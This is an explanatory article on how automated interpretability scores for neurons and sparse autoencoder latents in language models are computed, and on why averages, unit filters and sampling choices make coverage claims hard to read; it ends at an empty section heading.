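# How Much of a Model Do Interpretability Scores Cover?

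## What an explanation score measures and what coverage can mean

Automated interpretability methods describe the inside of a neural network in words. A language model reads examples of what makes one part of the network active and writes a short description of that part. The explanation score measures how well the description predicts the part's activity. Coverage is the share of the network, or of some stated total within it, that such descriptions account for. High scores don't imply high coverage, because they can all come from a small and unimportant fraction of the network.

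### Neurons, latents and activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer represents the token as a long list of numbers. In the part of the layer called the MLP, or feedforward block, each number belongs to a neuron and is that neuron's activation on the token.

Neurons that respond to only one thing seem to be rare in large language models, according to *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). In the ideal image classifier the paper describes, each neuron would fire only for a single feature, such as the colour red or a dog snout. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a more typical case, a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call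 such a neuron polysemantic.

The usual explanation is superposition. A network can represent more properties of its input than it has neurons if it gives each property its own direction, meaning its own combination of neurons. Directions that are nearly at right angles interfere with each other only slightly, and rare properties are seldom present at the same time. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five properties with two numbers. The networks stored only the two most important properties when the properties were present most of the time, but stored more than two, with some interference, when they were rare.

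Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a network with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive properties, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for only one property, the network predicts that token perfectly and guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two properties, the network always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7. Training for good prediction therefore favours the polysemantic neuron.

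Because neurons mix things up, many researchers rewrite the activations in a larger vocabulary before they describe anything. The common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with two layers. Its encoder turns the list of activations x into a much longer list, almost all zeros on any one token. Its decoder gives each entry a fixed direction d and adds the directions up again:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

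Here f₁(x) is the activation of the dictionary's first entry and b is a constant. Training penalises poor reconstruction and too much activity in the long list. Each entry is called a latent. Many papers use "feature" instead, but Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that this word already stands for several ideas. A transcoder has the same design but predicts a layer's output from that layer's input.

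The dictionaries vary widely in size. Bricken and colleagues mostly studied 4,096 latents from a layer of 512 neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of about 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Fewer than 300 of those latents were active on an average token. Neurons and latents both count as units here, meaning parts of a model that researchers describe and score one at a time.

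### From examples to a score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, set the pattern that most later work follows. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give a plain account of its three steps:

- Collect examples. The researchers ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 passages and kept, for each neuron, the 20 that activated it most.
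- Write a description. GPT-4, as the explainer, read those passages with the activations marked and produced a short phrase.
- Score it on held-out text. GPT-4, now as the scorer, saw only the phrase and some other passages, and predicted the neuron's activation on every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations.

Later pipelines often replace the token-by-token prediction with an easier question, such as which of several passages activate the unit.

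A description can fail this test by being too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, a research group that maintains one of the public pipelines, gives the example of a latent that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" covers every activating passage but also many others. The description "stop after don't" covers only activating passages but misses the cases with "won't". A score mixes both kinds of error, in proportions that depend on the scoring method and the passages in the test. The choice of passages matters a good deal. Bricken and colleagues sampled from the whole range of a unit's activations because many polysemantic neurons seem to respond to one concept in their strongest examples but not in weaker ones.

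An explanation score measures how well a description predicts when a unit is active on a particular selection of text. It doesn't measure how the unit affects the model's output, a limitation that OpenAI, where Bills and colleagues worked, acknowledged in its own method. A neuron that activates on full stops might help the model capitalize the next word or count sentences, and the description "full stops" would get the same score in either case. A high score also doesn't always show that the prediction came from the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found public test sets on which a rule that never reads the description beats the language-model scorer.

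### Why a mean or a showcase cannot give coverage

Recent papers still tend to summarize a whole model or dictionary with one average. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents a model trained so that only a few neurons are active at a time. It reports a mean score of 0.866 over 100 neurons, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. Guessing would score 0.5. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) tests 1,000 descriptions per family of SAEs, each on four active and four inactive passages, and averages the results into a score from 0 to 100.

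As a way of comparing two systems under the same test, that is reasonable. It does not tell a reader how many units have a good description. Take two invented sets of ten units, scored on a scale where 0 means no relation between prediction and truth and 1 means a perfect match:

| Set | Scores | Mean | Units at 0.5 or more | Units at 0.7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | ten at 0.58 | 0.58 | 10 | 0 |
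| Split | six at 0.94, four at 0.04 | 0.58 | 6 | 6 |

Every description in the uniform set is mediocre, while in the split set six are nearly complete and four are worthless. Which set has more explained units depends on the score required to count a unit as explained, and the mean doesn't help decide. The same applies to real results. A mean of 0.866 over 100 neurons could come from every neuron scoring 0.866, or from 26 neurons scoring 0.5, the guessing level, and the other 74 scoring almost perfectly.

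A mean score can also stay stable while the ranking of individual units changes. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored SAE latents of the small model Pythia-160M on four collections of text, and the mean of one common score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. But when they drew new example passages from the same collection, the ten highest-scoring latents from one draw overlapped with those from another about as little as expected by chance.

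A showcase has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't show how common such latents are. Bricken and colleagues closely examine a handful of latents, including one for Arabic script and one for DNA sequences, and say they picked cases that were easy to analyse. They rightly call the result an existence proof. Ten good examples prove that at least ten such latents exist, whether the dictionary has four thousand latents or thirty-four million.

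### What the share is a share of

Bricken and colleagues also asked how much of the model their interpretation explained, and introduced this as the question they were least able to answer. They posed it in several ways, asking how much of the layer's contribution to prediction they had made interpretable, how much of the model's behaviour they could understand, and, if there is a definite set of "true features", what fraction of them they had found. They called the measurement an important open question that needed work on both defining metrics and computing them efficiently. Their own results and those published since report fractions of quite different totals.

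The simplest measure of coverage is the fraction of units that have a good enough description. This fraction depends on which units are counted. In the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained, about 65% of the latents never activated on a sample of ten million tokens, and leaving those out of the total nearly triples the fraction.

**Activity.** Units differ greatly in how often and how strongly they activate, so one can instead ask what share of all activation falls on units with good descriptions. Consider a layer with three units, observed over 1,000 tokens, where A and B have excellent descriptions and C has none that works:

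| Unit | Good description? | Tokens on which it is active | Activation when active | Summed activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 10 | 2.0 | 20 |
| B | yes | 20 | 1.0 | 20 |
| C | no | 400 | 0.9 | 360 |

The same descriptions cover two of the three units, or 67%, but 40 of the 400 points of activation, or 10%.

The gap can also occur within a single unit. Templeton and colleagues found a latent whose strongest activations are almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones include other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, estimates by eye from the published graph that the Golden Gate Bridge label fits fewer than 10% of the times the latent is active. A reader replied that strong activations matter more to the model's predictions, and proposed dividing the summed activation on text about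 the Golden Gate Bridge by the summed activation on all text. That would raise the figure, though nobody in the exchange computed it. Bricken and colleagues give firmer numbers for their Arabic latent. Arabic script makes up 81% of all the tokens on which it is active, but only 25% of those on which it is barely active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active.

Weighting by activation strength makes sense for a latent, because its contribution to the reconstruction is proportional to its activation. It makes less sense for a neuron. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) reports that a neuron's effect on a network's outputs is spread quite evenly over all inputs, so a description that fits only its strongest activations misses much of what the neuron does.

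**Variance.** Coverage can also mean how much of the token-to-token variation in activations a reconstruction reproduces. In the three-unit layer, if the units point in perpendicular directions of equal length, A and B carry about 23% of the variance, which gives a third answer for the same descriptions. The SAEs of Templeton and colleagues reproduced at least 65% of the variance in the layer they studied. This share measures how well the dictionary reconstructs activations, and it would be the same even if no one could interpret any of the latents.

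*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring what share of an activation a description covers. One model describes a whole activation vector, rather than individual units, in a few paragraphs, and a second model rebuilds the vector from the text alone. The rebuilt vectors capture 60 to 80% of the variance, where always guessing the average vector would capture none. The descriptions can still mislead readers because they contain false statements, for instance that a passage about a dynasty names a particular king when it does not.

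**Prediction loss.** Loss measures how poorly a language model predicts the next token. Bricken and colleagues found that replacing the layer's activations with a reconstruction from their 4,096 latents preserved 79% of the layer's contribution to lowering the loss. A dictionary of 131,072 latents preserved 94.5%. They advised treating these figures with great caution because they expected each further percentage point to require more latents than the last, and because some of the latents might not be cleanly interpretable.

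These figures are also calculated from the latents' true activations, without using the descriptions. Bricken and colleagues suggested a stricter measure that replaces the true activations with ones predicted from the descriptions. They estimated that the naive version would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for one text of 4,096 tokens and a layer of 100,000 latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried the measure on one layer of Pythia-160M, using a transcoder with 32,768 latents. With the predicted activations, the model predicted text about as badly as if the transcoder's output had been all zeros.

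False alarms were the main reason. Only 32 latents are active on any token, so a scorer that is right about 99% of the inactive ones still wrongly switches on about 320. The actual rate was around 80%, which means more than 6,000 false alarms per token before any correction. A stronger scorer than the 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 used here would presumably do better, but it would need to be far more accurate. Descriptions that pass a test on a few dozen passages can be far too loose to replace the units they describe.

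Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. Under that definition, it is natural to measure coverage as the fraction of a set of prompts or tasks for which someone can trace how the model got to its answer. One tool for this is an attribution graph, a diagram of which latents influenced which. The result depends heavily on the prompts. For example, a well-described latent for DNA sequences adds a lot to coverage on genetics questions and nothing on questions about French grammar.

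The "true features" are the hardest total to use because nobody can count them. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions of a feature without settling on one, and in 2025 Sharkey and colleagues still listed the lack of a satisfying definition among the field's open problems. Researchers can at least check whether two dictionaries contain matching latents. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* compared 22 safety-related latents that Templeton and colleagues had listed from their dictionary of one million with those listed from the dictionary of 34 million, and found counterparts for seven. The published lists were probably not exhaustive, as a commenter objected, so the real overlap may well be higher.

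## Choosing which units to count

Before scoring, researchers usually exclude units that never activate or that activate too rarely to supply examples, and they sometimes exclude units that activate only weakly. The excluded units don't appear in the published distribution of scores, even as zeros. Excluding them can change a coverage figure by ten percentage points or by ninety, depending on how many there are.

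### Latents that never or hardly ever activate

Researchers call a latent dead if it never activates on the text they test it on, which leaves an explainer no examples to describe it from. Bricken and colleagues found 168 dead latents among their 4,096 after checking 100 million examples. Another 292 activated on fewer than one example in a million and had other unusual properties. They excluded both groups from their analysis, so their finding that latents are easier to interpret than neurons applies to the remaining 3,636.

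Whether a dead latent should count as unexplained depends on the claim. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which tests SAEs on artificial data with known features, treats dead latents as wasted capacity and a sign of problems in training. On that view, they are a defect of the dictionary, not an unexplained part of the language model. They also don't affect a measure of coverage based on activity. Even the 292 rare latents hardly affect it, since together they are active on fewer than one example in 3,400. Dead latents do matter to a claim about what share of the dictionary has good descriptions.

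A latent can be dead on one text and active on another. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs with about 131,000 latents per layer on Google's open model Gemma 2 9B. They used 10 million tokens of web text from the RedPajama collection, cut into 256-token passages. In an average layer, 15% of the latents never activated and about 30% activated no more than 200 times. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, only 5% never activated. On the Pile, a collection closer to the SAEs' training data, only 1% never activated even with 256-token passages, and the share with fewer than 200 activations fell to 15%. Going by these averages, some 18,000 latents per layer would look dead on RedPajama and alive on the Pile.

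Among the latents active enough to test, Paulo and colleagues found a median score of 0.74 on RedPajama and 0.76 on the Pile for telling which passages activate a latent, where guessing gives about 0.5. These medians do not show that one text left twice as many latents with few examples as the other.

The same filter can exclude a greater share of a larger dictionary. Only about 10% of the latents in a 16,000-latent SAE for the same model activated fewer than 200 times on RedPajama. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger SAE had learned more latents specific to its training data. A comparison using only latents that activated at least 200 times would cover about 90% of the smaller dictionary and 70% of the larger one.

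The amount of text also matters. If a latent activates at random on one token in a million, the chance that it never activates is less than 1 in 20,000 over 10 million tokens, but 73% over 320,000 tokens. Real activations tend to cluster in documents on a particular subject, which makes it easier to miss a latent.

### Enough examples to run the test

Some active latents have too few examples to score. In their tests of scoring methods, Paulo and colleagues showed the explainer 40 activating passages and used 100 for scoring, ten from each tenth of the latent's activation distribution. For a separate experiment on changing the model's output, they dropped any latent active on fewer than 200 of the 10 million tokens, or one in 50,000. That minimum rate is twenty times the cutoff Bricken and colleagues used.

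SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs, needs fewer examples. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes SAEBench's automated interpretability test, which uses 12 separate passages around each latent's strongest activations and 7 more sampled from its weaker ones. A latent that activates in only a dozen places can't provide all 19.

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) follows the same protocol and discards latents that have no activations left once the strongest are masked. It starts with more than 100 candidates per group so that 100 remain. This keeps the groups the same size but hides how many latents were discarded. If a group needed 160 candidates to reach 100, the reported sample would still be 100 and would leave out the 60 discarded latents.

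The losses can be very large when the text sample is small. Van der Ben and colleagues used 10,000 passages of 32 tokens from each collection, or 320,000 tokens, and wanted about 250 active latents per model. For Pythia-160M, they drew 300 latents at random and found 258 with at least one activating example. For Apertus-8B, a larger multilingual model, they had to draw 2,000 to get 264, partly because they counted a latent as active only above a fairly high threshold. Requiring ten activating examples would have reduced the 258 to 143 and the 264 to 130. For Apertus-8B, that requirement would have removed 51% of the active latents and left only 6.5% of the 2,000 drawn.

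van der Ben and colleagues describe the bias from the choice of text collection as small. That seems fair for the collections themselves, since between 221 and 244 of the Apertus latents were active on each of the four. The bias from requiring a minimum number of examples could be much bigger. Latents with ten examples in 320,000 tokens are the common ones, and a distribution of their scores says little about the rest.

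### Pools labelled interpretable

Some papers select a pool of "interpretable" latents before anyone has read or scored a description. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on a small Llama model, choosing for each token the layer that mattered most to the model's prediction. They counted a latent as interpretable if its activation exceeded 15 and it was active in at least four contexts within 10 million tokens. This left 5,319 latents, compared with 2,916 for a standard SAE of the same size and 2,784 for RouteSAE, an earlier method that also combines layers.

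These counts include only latents that activate strongly and more than a few times. Such latents may well be easier to describe than the others, but the filter doesn't test that. The filter also removes far more than dead latents. In the new SAE, 99.8% of latents activated at least once, so about 11,000 of the latents it removed were active.

Zeng and colleagues then drew 100 latents at random from each method's pool and had GPT-4o rate how consistent their activating examples were, from 1 to 5. The new SAE averaged 4.44 and the standard one 4.15. Because the draw was random, each mean is a fair estimate for its pool. The new SAE's pool is also larger, at 32% of its dictionary compared with 18% for the standard one, so the results are evidence in favour of the new method. But neither mean covers the latents outside its pool, so 4.44 is not an estimate of the quality of a typical latent among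 the 16,384.

### Putting bounds on the excluded units

A simple calculation shows how much the exclusions could matter. Count every excluded unit once as unexplained and once as explained. If there are N units in total, E of them excluded, and a share p of the scored ones pass, then:

lowest coverage = p × (N − E) / N

highest coverage = lowest coverage + E / N

Bricken and colleagues excluded 460 of 4,096 latents. If 70% of the other 3,636 had good enough descriptions, 2,545 latents would be explained. Coverage of all 4,096 would then be 62% if none of the excluded latents were explained and 73% if all of them were. The 11-point gap equals the share of latents that they excluded.

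The table applies the same invented pass rate of 70% to the other filters, to show the effect of the exclusions alone.

| Filter | Units kept | Lowest coverage | Highest coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues: dead and very rare latents removed | 3,636 of 4,096 | 62% | 73% |
| Paulo and colleagues: 200 activations required, Pile | about 85% | 60% | 75% |
| Paulo and colleagues: 200 activations required, RedPajama | about 70% | 49% | 79% |
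| Zeng and colleagues: "interpretable" pool | 5,319 of 16,384 | 23% | 90% |
| van der Ben and colleagues: ten examples required, Apertus-8B | 130 of 2,000 | 5% | 98% |

Someone who reports only the 70% in effect assumes that the excluded units would pass at the same rate as the rest. There is little evidence for or against this assumption. A rare latent might respond to one specific phrase and be very easy to describe, or it might be a leftover of training with no clear meaning.

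Anyone who thinks dead latents shouldn't count will find the bounds too pessimistic. Excluding these latents from the total is reasonable if the text was plentiful and close to the training data. In the first example, removing the 168 dead latents leaves 3,928, and coverage then lies between 65% and 72%. It is harder to justify excluding rare latents, because each of them does something on some text, so it is better to collect more examples. Running the test on the Pile instead of RedPajama would halve the gap between the bounds in the table, even with the same descriptions.

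### Drawing the sample

Scoring every unit is often impractical, so researchers score a sample. They should draw it at random from the full list of units, before applying any filter. Units that turn out to be dead or too rare then stay in the count, and researchers can calculate the bounds from the sample.

Other ways of choosing units can be useful but don't measure coverage. *SAEBench* (2025) notes that its supervised tests examine only a fraction of each SAE's latents, because the tests need concepts with labelled data. Latents found this way match things people already have words for, and are probably easier to describe than most.

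A sample from one layer supports a claim about that layer. Paulo and colleagues scored about 300 latents per layer in the larger Gemma SAEs and found lower scores in the earliest layers and fairly constant scores after the first few. *Beyond a Bag of Features* scored latents at roughly 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through the model, so it would miss such a dip at the start. Spreading 300 random draws over all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B would give only about seven per layer.

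Drawing a fixed number of units from each layer and then weighting the results by the number of units in the layer is usually better. The weights matter when dictionaries differ in size. If 50% of latents pass in a layer with 16,384 and 80% pass in a layer with 131,072, the plain average is 65%, but 77% of all latents pass.

Even a random sample has some error. If a share p of n sampled units pass, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the true share lies within about two standard errors of p in 95% of samples. If 70 of 100 sampled latents pass, the true share could plausibly be from 61% to 79%. If 700 of 1,000 pass, the range is 67% to 73%. Bricken and colleagues had a person rate only 162 latents and neurons because the work was slow. Even if all 162 had been latents, a 70% pass rate would have been uncertain by 7 points in each direction.

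Average scores vary less than this. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran SAEBench's automated interpretability test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. The mean score was 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, and Chanin calculates that two single runs must differ by about 0.016 before the difference is reliable. The share of latents that pass is measured less precisely. With 1,000 latents and a 70% pass rate, its standard error is 0.014, more than three times the variation in the mean, before counting any noise in the individual scores.

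The formula gives a misleading error of zero when every sampled unit passes. The rule of three covers this case. If none of n sampled units fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For example, if 3% of all units were failures, a random sample of 100 would contain none with probability 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5%. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, 3% is about 490 unexplained latents. If the sample came from a filtered pool of 5,319, the limit would be about 160 failures inside the pool, and there would be no limit on failures among the 11,065 latents outside it.

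A larger sample lowers the limit, but slowly. Even if 1,000 sampled latents all pass, as many as about 49 of the 16,384 could still fail. Random sampling is also a poor way to find a rare kind of unit. If 16 latents in that dictionary responded to something dangerous, a researcher would have to draw nearly 3,000 at random for a 95% chance of including at least one.

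## Scoring each unit and knowing the scale

After sampling and describing their units, researchers score each description, and the common methods use different scales. EleutherAI's example latent, which activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", can be used to compare these methods. Suppose its activation is 8 there and 0 everywhere else, and the explainer describes it too broadly as "the word stop".

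### Simulation

Simulation is the token-by-token test that Bills and colleagues introduced. With predictions on a scale from 0 to 10, the result for one short sentence might be:

| Token | Don't | stop | now | at | the | bus | stop | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "the word stop" | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the two rows:

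r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √( Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² )

Here aᵢ is the true activation on token i, sᵢ is the predicted one, and ā and s̄ are their averages. For this sentence the formula gives 60 / √(56 × 150), or 0.65. The mistake on the bus stop lowers the score by about a third. On text where "stop" only follows "don't", the same description would score 1.

The correlation runs from −1 to 1, and predictions unrelated to the true activations score 0 on average. Its square is the share of the variance in the true activations that the predictions account for. A description that scores 0.8 accounts for 64% of the variance on the tested text, and one that scores 0.15 accounts for about 2%. The first therefore accounts for almost thirty times as much variance as the second, though its score is only about five times as high.

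That share assumes the predictions are first rescaled and shifted to fit as well as possible. The correlation is the same whether the scorer predicts 10, 8 or 0.8 on the right token, so a high simulation score doesn't mean the predicted numbers could replace the real ones without that adjustment.

Simulation is also expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 latents on 100 passages each, one token at a time, would cost about $18,700 with a 70-billion-parameter scorer. Detection and fuzzing would each cost less than $700. Researchers also don't always mean the same thing by simulation. Van der Ben and colleagues define it token by token, but in their published prompt they seem to ask for one number per text.

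### Detection and fuzzing

Detection replaces the numbers with a yes-or-no verdict on whether each passage activates the unit. In its first version, EleutherAI used 50 activating passages, five from each tenth of the activation range, and 20 random passages on which the latent was inactive. A scorer that answered "active" every time would be right on 50 of the 70, or 71%. EleutherAI therefore reported balanced accuracy:

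balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of active items accepted + share of inactive items rejected)

Answering "active" every time now scores 0.5, the same as tossing a coin, and a perfect scorer gets 1. Some papers instead report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen active item ranks above a randomly chosen inactive one, with ties counting half. For yes-or-no answers, the two scores are equal.

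The description "the word stop" scores very well on detection because the activating passages all contain the word and random passages rarely do. If one passage in 1,000 contains "stop", there is only about a 10% chance that a sample of 100 random passages includes at least one. Wrongly accepting that passage would lower balanced accuracy by half a percentage point.

In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens marked, and the scorer says whether the marks fit the description. EleutherAI's version uses activating passages for both right and wrong items, and marks randomly chosen inactive tokens in the wrong ones. Given the description "the word stop", the scorer would have to accept "don't stop now" with "stop" marked and reject it with "now" marked. Neuronpedia's *eleuther_fuzz*, the version on a public site for browsing latents, uses 100 activating passages and 100 inactive ones with random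 tokens marked. A scorer can often judge these items from the subject of the passage, without locating the right token. Both versions have a chance level of 0.5, and "the word stop" would do well on either.

Token-based and passage-based methods can disagree sharply about the same description. In one example from Paulo and colleagues, a latent is active on "is" in sentences such as "This is needed because". Its description, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. A scorer given a marked "is" can confirm that it fits, but nearly any sentence contains such a verb, so the description doesn't help identify the passages that activate the latent. Another latent, described as responding to web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. A scorer can easily recognise a marked web address, but simulation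 requires it to work out which parts of the address activate the latent.

### Embedding, surprisal and purity

Three other methods rank passages instead of asking for a verdict on each.

An embedding score uses a small model to turn the description and every passage into vectors, ranks the passages by their similarity to the description, and takes the AUROC of that ranking. This costs about $50 per 100,000 latents. It works badly when the passages share a word but not a subject. For example, passages containing "don't stop" can be about music, smoking or traffic, and may not resemble a description of the word "stop". Paulo and colleagues found this problem with a latent that responds to "plus". Its description scored 0.73 on simulation but 0.43 on embedding, because the activating sentences were about installation costs, potato bread and comic books.

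A surprisal score measures how much a description helps a language model predict the passage. For passage x and description z, the scorer computes

log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

where z₀ is a fixed filler description, "Various unrelated sentences." A good description should raise the probability of activating passages more than that of others, and the score is again an AUROC. Chance is 0.5 for both methods. Over 800 descriptions, Paulo and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.79 between embedding and surprisal scores, but only 0.28 between embedding and simulation and 0.15 between surprisal and simulation. Fuzzing agreed with simulation much better, at 0.75.

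Purity reverses the roles. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, had a language model rate how clearly each passage expresses the described concept, from 0 for not at all to 2 for clearly. They dropped the passages rated 1, ranked the rest by the unit's true activation, and computed the average precision:

AP = Σ (rⱼ − rⱼ₋₁) × pⱼ

For each rank j, the precision pⱼ is the share of the top j passages that express the concept, and rⱼ is the share of all concept passages that are in the top j. Suppose ten passages are ranked by how strongly they activate the unit. The top five contain "don't stop", "won't stop", "don't stop", "don't stop" and "won't stop", in that order, and the other five don't contain "stop". For the description "stop after don't", the concept is present at ranks 1, 3 and 4, where the precision is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/4. The purity is the average of these, 0.81.

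Purity runs from 0 to 1 but has no fixed chance level. Ranking those ten passages at random would give an average purity of 0.45. With many passages, the chance level approaches the share of them that express the concept, so it might be 0.1 for one description and 0.5 for another.

On the same ten passages, "the word stop" gets a purity of 1, because no passage has the word without the activation. Puri and colleagues show the same weakness in a real latent that responds to the idiom "under someone's belt" but had the description "belt". Its purity was high, and they found the problem with a measure they call clarity. For this measure, a language model writes new passages from the description, and the researchers check whether these activate the unit more than random text does. Most sentences about belts did not. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) also reports clarity and purity as separate scores.

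Dropping the middle rating makes units look purer than they are. In one comparison by Puri and colleagues, GPT-4o rated 24,766 items as partly expressing a concept and 19,716 as clearly expressing it. Leaving out the partial cases would discard more than half of the items rated as expressing the concept at all, and it is often hardest to tell whether the description fits these items.

### Intruder detection and human ratings

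Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, score latents without using descriptions. A person or a language model sees five passages of 32 tokens and has to pick out the one that doesn't activate the latent. The other four activate it with strengths from the same tenth of its range, and their active tokens are marked. The fifth passage activates other latents and has a similar number of random tokens marked. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time, and the latent's score is the average accuracy across all the tenths of its range.

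Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 56 latents from a small language model and averaged 65%, or 78% on the strongest activations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores correlated with theirs at 0.84.

The "stop" latent would be easy, since four passages would have "stop" marked and the fifth would have something like "river". Picking out the fifth would show that the latent follows a pattern an evaluator can recognise, but it wouldn't test whether "the word stop" is a good description of that pattern. Latents that pass this test are therefore good candidates for a description, but they can't count as explained until someone tests a description of them.

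Human ratings usually cover more than activation. Bricken and colleagues had their rater form an interpretation of each unit and then award points for several things:

- up to 3 for confidence in the interpretation
- up to 5 for how well the strongly activating tokens fit it
- up to 3 for how well it fits the next tokens that the unit makes more likely
- 1 if some of those next tokens don't fit but have clearly weaker effects
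- up to 3 for how specific the interpretation is

The maximum is 14, not 15, because a rater who gives full marks for the next tokens has no misfits left to earn the single point. No one can calculate a chance level for a rating like this. A rater might well give a few points to a description of a different unit, and the only way to find out is to include some of those without telling the rater.

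Paulo and colleagues used a simpler scale, from 1 (the description is unrelated to the text) to 4 (it describes the activating tokens). They averaged the ratings over at least five passages for each of 81 descriptions. Fuzzing scores had the highest rank correlation with these ratings, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. Surprisal and embedding had much lower correlations, at 0.34 and 0.32.

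### What a score of 0.6 means

A score is easier to read as a position between guessing and perfection:

rescaled score = (score − chance) / (maximum − chance)

| Method | What the scorer judges | Range | Chance | 0.6 after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | each token | −1 to 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Detection | passages | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Fuzzing | marked tokens | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
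| Embedding, surprisal | passages | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Purity | passages | 0 to 1 | share expressing the concept | 0.56 if the share is 0.1, 0.20 if it is 0.5 |
| Intruder detection | passages with marked tokens | 0 to 1 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Rating by Bricken and colleagues | the whole unit | 0 to 14 | unknown | does not apply |

A detection score of 0.6 is only slightly better than a random description would get. When Paulo and colleagues gave latents random descriptions, the median score was 0.51 on each of fuzzing, detection and embedding. A simulation score of 0.6 is considerably better than a detection score of 0.6, and an intruder score of 0.6 is about what people get on an average latent.

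Rescaling aligns the chance levels but doesn't make the tests equally hard, so a rescaled 0.5 on intruder detection isn't equivalent to a simulation score of 0.5. Balanced accuracy converts exactly to correlation in one special case, when half the items are active, all of them equally strongly, and the scorer makes false positives and false negatives equally often. A balanced accuracy of 0.6 then corresponds to a correlation of 0.2, or 4% of the variance, and a correlation of 0.6 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of 0.8.

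Some papers report scores that are already rescaled. Puri and colleagues report clarity as |2 × AUROC − 1|, so a clarity of 0.6 means an AUROC of either 0.8 or 0.2. Because the formula takes the absolute value, a unit that is less active on the described text can score as high as one that is more active on it.

### Which passages go into the test

Simulation usually uses top-and-random text, which combines the passages on which the unit is most active with passages drawn at random. Paulo and colleagues say this gives a stable score from few examples but introduces some bias.

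Neurons are often active on ordinary text, so the random passages test the description on everyday activations. For a sparse latent, they test almost nothing except whether the description predicts inactivity. If a latent is active on one token in 10,000, ten random passages of 32 tokens have about a 3% chance of containing any activation. If the latent stays at zero throughout a set, the correlation is undefined. The random half can still reveal that a description wrongly predicts activity in ordinary text, but moderate and weak activations go almost untested.

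One remedy is to publish the parts of a score separately. *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives*, a forum post, applied the method of Bills and colleagues to several kinds of units. It gives separate mean scores for the top passages, the random passages and the two combined, so readers can see whether a good combined score also holds for each kind of passage.

Full-range sampling instead takes the same number of activating passages from every tenth of the unit's activation range, as Paulo and colleagues did in their tests with 100 active and 100 inactive passages. This can reveal that a description is too narrow, which a test using only the strongest passages can hide. One of their latents responds to "buffer" in the sense of something that separates or protects, but also to "buff" and to the television character Buffy. A description written from the strongest examples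 mentioned only the first sense and scored 0.74 on detection, while one written from examples across the range mentioned all three and scored 0.93.

Drawing examples from the whole range doesn't always produce a better description. For a latent related to food and leftovers, the strongest examples led to a description that scored 0.89, while examples from the whole range led to a vague one about prepositions and articles that scored 0.54. This difference concerns how to write descriptions, and the full-range test still identified the better one in both cases.

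Full-range sampling gives the weakest tenth of activations as much weight as the strongest tenth, although strong activations contribute more to a reconstruction. It also still uses random inactive passages, which rarely include the near misses, such as a bus stop, that would show that a description is too broad.

Papers that use the same name for a score may differ on all of these points. Van der Ben and colleagues ran detection on each latent's ten most active passages and ten random ones. Their detection scores and those of Paulo and colleagues come from different tests, though both have a chance level of 0.5.

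### Recall, precision and "don't stop"

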